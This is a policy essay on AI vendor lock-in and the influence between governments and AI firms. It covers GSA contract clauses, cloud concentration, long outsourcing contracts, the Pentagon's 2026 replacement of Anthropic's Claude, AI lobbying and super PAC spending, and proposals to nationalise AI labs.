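After objections from industry, GSA published a revised clause in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that the new title referred to data within large language models instead of AI systems in general. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions. Contractors no longer had to disclose trade secrets in their documentation, and GSA capped their liability for decommissioning a system.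 The government would presumably have to pay any costs above the cap, which could make it more reluctant to leave a provider.

GSA issued the clause for immediate use around the end of September and made it mandatory from 19 October. The reactions in Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) mainly concern government data and a rule against ideological bias, with little about the cost of changing supplier. The data rules may still reduce lock-in. A provider that learned from an agency's cases would know things about the agency's work that no rival knew, as the General Farmers did about French taxes. Stopping the provider from reusing that information gives rivals a fairer chance at the next contract.

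None of this shows yet that the clause makes switching easier. An agency can receive every document in an open format and still find that instructions written for the old model work badly with the new one. A useful test would be to record how long an agency takes to move one working system to another provider and how many errors it makes afterwards.

### Cloud hosting and a small number of suppliers

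AI models usually run in large commercial data centres, so an agency can depend on a cloud company as well as on the maker of the model. About 95 percent of British central and local public bodies bought services from the largest cloud companies in 2023/24, according to The Next Web (2026). The share rises to 99 percent of more than 1,100 organisations if it includes software that runs on those companies' platforms. Public bodies spent £17.7 billion with major technology suppliers, of which £9.9 billion went to the large cloud companies or their resellers.

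An agency can sometimes change its AI provider or its cloud host without changing both. OpenAI sells to US governments directly, through resellers and through cloud marketplaces, so a buyer may be able to keep ChatGPT while moving to another host. Bundles make this less attractive. Google's OneGov deal combines Gemini with 20 percent off Google's cloud services, and an agency that moved its data there for the discount would have one more reason to keep Gemini.

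Britain's competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft held entrenched power in the cloud market, but it chose voluntary commitments from them over binding rules. Such commitments could bring changes sooner than a legal fight, but the companies profit when customers find it hard to leave, and a regulator has less power to enforce a promise than a rule.

Computer Weekly reported in November 2026 that ten of the eleven AI tools used by the Cabinet Office, the British government's central department, run on US firms' models, and that the government has withheld its plans for keeping the tools running if access fails. There may be a security reason for withholding the plans, but without them outsiders cannot check how quickly the Cabinet Office could replace a model, or whether it could at all.

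The ten tools may not all depend on one firm, and some may be able to run on several firms' models. But switching between American providers protects a foreign government only against trouble at one company. Suppose that in a given year each provider has a 2 percent chance of failing independently, and there is a 1 percent chance that the US government restricts all of them at once. A department with one provider then has about a 3 percent chance of losing its service. Adding a second provider cuts this to about 1 percent, and adding a third barely lowers it further.

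In July 2026 the House of Commons science committee cited US limits on access to the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models as evidence that Britain might not be able to rely on its allies for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The Bennett School (2025) had written the previous October that government departments and hospital trusts increasingly adopt AI through a single foreign vendor's platform, on terms the vendor can change without British consent.

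The government had just announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including chips, computing and skills. Domestic chips and computing could help the department withstand a cutoff from abroad, but only if it also had a model it could legally run on them, such as an open-weight one.

The usual way to avoid depending on one AI provider is to buy from several, but this works only if another provider can take over a given task, as the Pentagon learned when it broke with Anthropic. The Pentagon has agreements with eight vendors for AI in classified systems. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* concludes that this prevents lock-in, which is too strong, because the Pentagon could depend on all eight if each vendor's model does a different job.

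USAi lets agencies compare models, which should make this kind of substitution easier. It now charges a platform fee on top of usage costs (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*), so an agency that cares only about this year's budget may prefer to buy one model directly. In the earlier example, moving to another provider cost 90 after a year's use. If a platform reduced that to 30, the most the provider could charge would fall from 190 to 130. An agency that expects its provider to use its bargaining power should be willing to pay up to 60 for that reduction.

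### Long contracts

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, has a ten-year, £175 million deal with Quantexa, a London company whose software links scattered records about the same people and businesses.

A long contract gives the supplier time to learn how HMRC's records work and lets both sides plan their spending. A firm that might lose the work after a year would have less reason to invest in doing it well. But ten years is a long time in AI, and a supplier whose product was the best at the start could fall behind several times before the contract ends. How much that would harm HMRC depends largely on whether it can leave early, at a price set in advance, and take its linked records in a usable form.

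American state and local governments often adopt a contract that another state has negotiated, which saves them from running their own competition. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can commit many governments to the same flawed terms. The median value in a set of more than 600 state contracts from 2023 was about $1 million, so few of these small buyers could justify hiring their own AI lawyers and engineers. Joint purchasing probably still makes sense for them if the lead state negotiates a good exit clause. Agencies also acquire AI when they renew broader technology contracts that now include it, and in those cases nobody may have compared AI products.

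Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has shown how hard it can be to leave a long technology contract. In 2004 its predecessor signed the Aspire contract, under which Capgemini and Fujitsu ran most of the tax authority's computer systems. Margetts and Dunleavy put the contract's value at £10 billion and its share of HMRC's technology spending at 84 percent. The original term was ten years, but extensions lengthened it to 18.

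The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines government spending for Parliament, reviewed Aspire in 2014. It found that HMRC had spent £7.9 billion by that March and that Capgemini and Fujitsu had together made £1.2 billion in profit, about 15 percent of the total. The systems were reliable and collected the taxes, but HMRC had done too little to test whether it was paying a fair price. In earlier renegotiations, it had also given up bargaining power in return for quick savings. French ministers made a similar choice when they took cash from tax farmers at the start of a lease.

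HMRC replaced the contract in stages. It set up its own technology company, moved some of the suppliers' staff into it and continued to buy other services from the old suppliers. England's customs commissioners had likewise taken over most of the tax farmers' employees in 1671. The extra years are the clearest sign of how hard it was to leave, although some of them also reflect HMRC's choice to move slowly and avoid interrupting tax collection.

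In 2014 the Cabinet Office told departments not to sign technology contracts worth more than £100 million without an exceptional reason, and not to extend existing ones automatically. The Quantexa deal is above that limit, even allowing for inflation, but it is far smaller than Aspire, which cost about £800 million a year. HMRC could therefore probably survive a dispute with Quantexa much more easily. A spending cap limits how much of an agency one supplier can control, but a small contract can still be hard to leave if other systems depend on the supplier's results.

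An exit plan addresses that problem more directly. It should specify which records and instructions the supplier must hand over, how long the supplier must keep the old system running and what it may charge for doing so. The agency then needs to rehearse the plan on a small part of the work, because a supplier can easily promise to help with a transfer that neither side expects to happen.

### Losing the people who could do the work

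Aspire was part of a larger change in British and American government. From the 1980s, agencies contracted out their computing, sometimes by transferring whole departments to private firms. Margetts and Dunleavy write that many agencies were no longer even an "intelligent customer", one that knows enough to specify the work and judge the result. British departments then wrote contracts so large that only the biggest companies could bid, so the departments had few alternatives when a contract ended.

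The effects lasted for decades. By 2009 only 0.5 percent of the British benefits department's dealings with the public took place online, although more than half of the people it served had broadband. Many officials had no internet access at work and had to go home to see their own department's website. US contracting law preserved more competition, and several European countries kept their contracts small.

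Margetts and Dunleavy also cite earlier research on seven countries, in which governments made less digital progress where large contractors had more power. This is useful evidence, but it does not show that the contractors caused the slow progress, because a government that was already bad at technology might have been more likely both to sign a huge contract and to fall behind. Contractors were also only part of the problem. Margetts and Dunleavy interviewed more than 45 officials and technology leaders, and they describe senior civil servants who had little interest in the internet and thought online services should be basic.

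Governments mainly lost computer specialists under the old contracts, but with an AI system that handles benefit claims, they may lose the staff who understand benefits. Suppose an office has 100 experienced caseworkers, 10 percent leave each year, and it hires no replacements because the software does the work. It would have about 48 left after seven years and 35 at the end of a ten-year contract. The office could cancel the contract at any time, but training enough replacements would take years.

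The remaining caseworkers may also lose their skills if they only approve the software's recommendations. Deciding a random sample of cases themselves would keep them in practice and reveal the system's errors, but it would use some of the money the software was supposed to save.

Governments have begun to rebuild their technical teams. Scott Kupor, who runs the US government's personnel office, said in November 2026 that its Tech Force had 500 engineers, roughly half the original goal. That is about one engineer for every 7,000 federal employees who, according to GSA, have been given access to AI tools. A small team can write better contracts and test competing models, but it cannot maintain many systems for that many people.

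The British government's own engineers have built much of Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. This reduces the government's reliance on the kind of contractor that ran Aspire, and officials can change the tools themselves. The underlying models still come from outside government, and News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance* records critics' concern that the government is making large technology firms part of its daily work. One critic proposed a public record of Humphrey's mistakes, which would help officials decide whether to keep using it.

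An agency that wants to be able to leave its AI provider needs both engineers and caseworkers, but a Tech Force recruits only engineers. In-house engineers can replace a model or move a database, though they usually cannot tell whether a disability claim should have been decided differently.

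## What happened when the Pentagon tried to replace Anthropic

When the Pentagon decided in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude models, it had a large budget, several rival suppliers and the power to make its contractors comply. Removing Claude still took about seven months. The two sides fought over the decision in court, so many of their emails and memos are now public.

### Claude's military work

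US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Claude also worked inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses classified data and helps the military choose targets. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

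Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see what military users asked Claude to do. At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

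### What each side wanted

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The district court later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

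Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, which he said were for the president and the American people to decide. An unnamed senior official also said, in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that there was a large grey area around both limits and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use separately. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception. If that is right, it is the Pentagon's best argument, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to decide.

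Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that Anthropic knew how its models failed, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. The company also said AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

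Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could buy from other companies. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon but accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The remaining dispute was over what the government could do to a company that declined.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The government had never before applied this label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Michael kept negotiating, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice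 of the designation, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Military procurement law | Supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
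| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising them. Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden.

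The appeals court in Washington focused on future versions of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. Katsas thought this created a risk under the 2018 law, even if Anthropic's motives were good. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces the terms of its contract.

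Both courts were partly right about the technology. Anthropic had no control over the Claude models already installed, but a buyer that needs regular updates depends on how the provider trains them. Katsas's reasoning applies to every AI provider, so it supports having several suppliers more strongly than it supports excluding Anthropic.

The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while Katsas thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Michael's friendly email of 4 March makes it hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a saboteur, but it is consistent with either motive.

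The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors and most of its work for civilian agencies.

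### How long the removal took

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly after Trump's order. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. But blocking an assistant is much easier than replacing it. Lin's injunction in March let agencies go back to using Claude.

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days from early March, or until about 1 September, to replace Anthropic. Sources told *The Washington Post* that the military was then using Claude through Maven in the campaign against Iran and would continue until a replacement was ready, as McNamee reported.

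Officials described a fairly smooth transition. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, including all the work on Maven, which had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of the month. The Russian outlet BFM.ru had already reported the same figure on 26 August (*Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*). The last tenth may have been the hardest to move, although both figures are round and may measure different things. By 5 October, about five weeks after the original deadline, the Pentagon had confirmed that it no longer used Anthropic's products.

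hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026) reports that unnamed users, including former military staff and contractors, told the BBC that Claude had still been in active use for data analysis a week earlier. That is compatible with Michael's timetable unless they were using Claude in Maven, in which case he was wrong to say that all of Maven had moved months before.

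Some of the delay probably came from testing. Claude can't be patched like ordinary software, so a new version has to replace the old one completely. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each version before the military can use it, and a rival's model presumably needs similar checks. In June, halfway through the 180 days, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026).

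Security clearance may also have limited the choice of supplier. Generals began calling small AI firms after the break (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*), but Anthropic's vetting had taken 18 months, and a firm without clearance that needed as long could not have taken over classified work by September.

Contractors' trade associations told the district court that some members needed to re-engineer products they sold to the government, and that members had no clear guidance on products Claude had helped to make. A company that had used Claude to write part of its software might not know whether it had to rewrite that part. The associations were supporting Anthropic in court and did not estimate the cost of this work.

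### The firms that took over

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. Scientific American reports that the company first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after its staff and the public protested.

If OpenAI got the limits that Anthropic had wanted, the Pentagon's objection was probably not to the limits themselves. Whether it did depends on the exact wording, because a clause that forbids only illegal surveillance would let the Pentagon do everything it had asked Anthropic to allow. Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer.

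Google and xAI also supplied replacements, but less is public about their terms. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so both firms presumably accepted one. Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Michael said the change had "been great". He told reporters that people working with Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok faster than either. They were presumably comparing new models with an older Claude, so some improvement was likely whichever company the Pentagon chose.

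An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less impressed with the government's AI tools. This official pays for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. But the complaint was mainly about GenAI.mil, which did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox. It is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's models are worse than Claude, and no evidence about the classified systems where Claude was no longer used. Neither Michael nor the official described a test of the old and new models on the same files.

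Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whether or not it fell out with the supplier, because that model might fall behind its competitors.

### Why the Pentagon did not have to back down

When d'Ormesson cancelled the General Farms' lease in 1783, the company could hurt the king more than he could hurt it, because its refusal to pay its notes threatened the rest of his credit. Anthropic had lent the government no money and could not switch off the installed models. It could withhold only new versions and help with the move to a replacement, and Amodei had offered that help.

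The government could do far more damage to Anthropic. The company estimated that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its $200 million agreement. It gave this estimate while asking a court for protection, and Lin's injunction prevented some of the harm. Still, a supplier with many customers can lose a great deal when a government tells them to stop buying from it.

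The French crisis also moved much faster. Holders of the company's notes could demand their money immediately, and the king gave way within about a week. An installed AI model keeps working after the customer and supplier fall out, and becomes outdated only over months. The Pentagon could therefore go on using Claude in wartime while it tested replacements, and could miss its own deadline without an obvious crisis. An agency that uses a model hosted on the provider's servers would be more exposed, because the provider could cut off access in a day.

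D'Ormesson had no replacement for the General Farmers' loans or staff, while the Pentagon had a new supplier almost at once. The Pentagon was more like a king who auctions a small tax farm and can replace the winner with the runner-up. The General Farmers survived by withholding money as a group, but the AI firms did not act together. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, while their employers kept selling to the Pentagon.

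The Pentagon kept to its decision, but the government as a whole did not cut ties with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. Rivals could take over Claude's work in Maven, but officials apparently still wanted Anthropic's newest model for other purposes.

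### How far the case applies elsewhere

Most agencies could not copy what the Pentagon did. A city benefits office can't threaten a supplier's business with its other customers or count on judges to defer to it in wartime. It would also need a contract that made the supplier keep working during the switch to a replacement, whereas Hegseth announced that Anthropic would do so for up to six months. A small office would have fewer systems to convert, but it might have nobody able to do the work.

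The Pentagon also replaced only the models inside Maven. It kept Maven itself, which Palantir built and which connects the models to classified data. Seven months is therefore a guide to how long it takes to change the model inside a working system. Replacing Palantir would mean moving the data and rebuilding the tools that military staff use every day, and the dispute with Anthropic doesn't show how long that would take.

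## How AI providers and governments influence each other

The Pentagon replaced Claude without Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic and its rivals try to shape the laws that govern them. Tax farmers gained influence through payments to officials, shared ownership, involvement in rule-making, loans and long leases. AI firms use some of these channels but don't have them all.

### Lobbying and election spending

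OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) uses the companies' disclosures to put their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million.

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in that quarter. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to a Financial Times report summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic's figure had nearly tripled in a year.

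The AI industry spends far more on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, their leaders and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Two rival networks dominated the spending. The table draws on Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

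| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic; Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Position | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

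Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge calculates from federal election records that the two networks spent $21.3 million of their $50.7 million in primary spending on his race, a little less than the table suggests. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without gaining an obvious ally.

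The donors did no better in the general election. Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

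Election results are a poor measure of influence, though. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where the candidates would probably have won anyway but may still be grateful. And a legislator who watched the network spend $8 million against Bores might hesitate to write a similar law. The results don't show how often either happens.

Voters would have struggled to tell what the donors wanted. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". According to The Intercept's findings, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a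 watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

The New York Post reported that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, part of the rival network (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Sledge notes that Anthropic did not allow its gifts to be spent on elections. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

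Public First's spending in favor of AI regulation contradicts a pro-regulation advocate's statement to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". AI firms spent tens of millions of dollars fighting each other, whereas the General Farmers made their gifts to ministers as one company. A politician who offends one network of AI firms may therefore find support from the other.

### The bill Anthropic drafted

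The two networks' backers agree on more than their campaigns suggest. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden several state laws on advanced AI, including the RAISE Act. Public First had spent about $15 million supporting that act's co-author. Leading the Future also wants federal law to replace state rules, so the main disagreement is over how strict the federal law should be.

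Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

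Outside evaluators would also check each company's models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July, to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FedRAMP assessors who kept their doubts about Microsoft out of official reports had a similar reason to please their client.

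Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft would require a judge to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. The Commerce Department could also never set its own safety standards, so outdated rules would stay in force until Congress acted. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research.

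Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself after its treatment by the Trump administration. There is a reasonable case for making officials convince a court, because an agency could otherwise use a safety law to punish a company it disliked. But this requirement would also protect a company whose model was dangerous. A law could instead let the government act at once and guarantee the company a quick hearing afterwards.

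The draft is also hard to reconcile with the older suspicion that Anthropic wants strict rules to hold back its competitors, though both criticisms could be right. If every developer had to buy a $5 million evaluation, a firm with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it and a firm with $100 million would spend 5 percent. A law can burden small rivals like this and still make it very hard for the government to stop a large company's model. How far this draft would have done so depends on which developers it covered.

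Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals as a bill (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026)). He promised to revise the wording on state laws. In December Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, said that he had not read the draft bill and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)).

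Lawmakers who ask a company to draft legislation may lack the expertise to write it themselves, much as French ministers relied on the tax farmers' figures. But Congress already had a competing bill, and critics criticized the draft in detail within days of its publication. The General Farmers' figures got no such scrutiny before ministers signed a lease.

### Shares and jobs

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised the company. Intel supplies hardware rather than the models that agencies use. Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* mentions proposals for the government to take shares in those two companies as well, to start a national investment fund.

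Such a fund would earn profits for the public, unlike the shares in the General Farms that French courtiers held, but it could still make the government more reluctant to regulate. Campaign Legal Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. If the fund held a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by 5 percent would cost the fund $5 billion on paper.

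Officials' private investments are closer to the French case. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025. That November, The New York Times counted at least 449 stakes he held in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules.

People also move between AI firms and government. Scott Kupor, the head of the US government's personnel office, was previously a managing partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2025 the US Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time officers. In the other direction, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

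Governments need people who understand AI, and many of those people have worked for the companies that build it. These work histories, like the list of French courtiers who held shares in the General Farms, are evidence of possible conflicts of interest but not of their effects.

### Growth and tax revenue

The US and British governments borrow from bond markets, so no AI provider can cut off their credit as the General Farmers threatened to do to Louis XVI. AI providers also have no equivalent of the life leases that Ottoman tax farmers held, and even HMRC's long contract with Quantexa has an end date.

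A government might still be lenient with AI firms because it wants the growth their investment brings. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computers, related equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4 percent of the economy. That figure overstates the country's dependence on AI because it includes ordinary office computers and software, and because much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $60 on imported chips, the US economy grows by only $40.

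Smaller countries may be more exposed to pressure from AI firms. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) report that technology contributed 17.7 percent of Singapore's economy in 2024, and suggest that AI firms could resist regulation by threatening to leave. But the figure covers the whole technology industry, and they give no example of an AI firm making this threat in Singapore.

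Growth is also a poor guide to tax revenue. US law lets companies deduct the full cost of much new equipment immediately. A company with a profit of $100 before the deduction that buys $60 worth of servers can pay tax on $40 that year, whereas it would pay tax on $88 if it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years. An investment boom can therefore raise growth while temporarily lowering corporate tax receipts. Stock market gains and data centre workers' wages bring in other taxes, so total revenue could rise or fall.

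The whole AI industry also shares any influence that comes from economic growth. A government worried about its economy might avoid a rule that all AI firms disliked, but it would have little reason to favour the provider that sorts its benefit claims.

### Influence that comes from doing the state's work

A rough test of whether a firm's influence comes from running a state function is whether the firm would lose that influence if the government stopped buying its products. Most AI lobbying and election spending is ordinary corporate influence that doesn't depend on selling to the government. Leading the Future's donors, for example, could have spent just as much if no agency used ChatGPT. Campaign Legal Center notes that they copied the cryptocurrency industry, and that oil and drug companies have spent heavily on politics for decades.

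*Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (Cohen, 2025) describes a form of power that depends more on what the companies operate. It defines oligarchy as extreme wealth that its owners use to gain and protect lasting personal advantage. Ignacio Cofone's review in Jotwell contrasts today's technology owners with nineteenth-century industrialists, who controlled much of the economy. Technology owners also control systems that other people need to speak, trade and sometimes govern, and they can build their own rules into those systems without asking a legislature.

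Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were private rules of roughly this kind, and they lasted only as long as the Pentagon accepted them. The case supports Cohen's view that suppliers can make rules for a state, but suggests that a state with other suppliers can refuse those rules.

Microsoft's GCC High is a better example of a provider gaining influence by doing the government's work. So many agencies already used the cloud service that FedRAMP could not refuse to approve it without disrupting them. Microsoft did not need a campaign donation to gain this influence. A regulator would be in the same position if an agency relied on an AI system that the agency could not quickly replace.

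Cohen also considers the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in early 2025. According to another review in Jotwell, earlier deregulatory politics had not radically restructured government agencies. However, DOGE is weak evidence about AI contracts because Musk's authority came from the president rather than from anything his companies supplied.

### When governments put pressure on AI firms

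Some observers think states now influence AI companies more than the companies influence states. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, written before the courts had ruled on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, argues that states are capturing firms whose technology they consider critical. It predicts that AI companies will stay private while governments control the use of the most important models. It also says that when national security is at stake, the Western system produces much the same result as China's, where Communist Party committees sit inside major firms.

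That comparison goes too far. Anthropic won one of its two cases, kept most of its work for civilian agencies and gave $20 million to a political group during the dispute. A Chinese company could not have done the same. ECAEF also cites the European Union's retreat from parts of its AI law, which it attributes to competition and American lobbying. If that explanation is right, governments gave way in that case.

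Singh and Reuel argue that the relationship between governments and AI providers is not always zero-sum. A government can cut off a company's chips or electricity, but it can also subsidise the company and gain a stronger military in return. The Pentagon took both approaches at once when it excluded Anthropic and gave work to OpenAI.

### The argument over nationalisation

A state would reclaim AI most completely by owning the companies that make it. Schneier and Sanders argued in August 2026 that the US should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. They doubt that either company can earn a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train, lose their lead within months and face free competitors that are nearly as good.

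Under this plan, the research teams would become something like the national laboratories, which Congress oversees, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like public utilities. Executives and investors would get no special payout, and researchers' pay would follow civil service rules. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

The plan to buy the two companies depends on a collapse that had not happened by the autumn. Each company was then worth close to $1 trillion, so buying both would have cost about ten times the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends on research and development.

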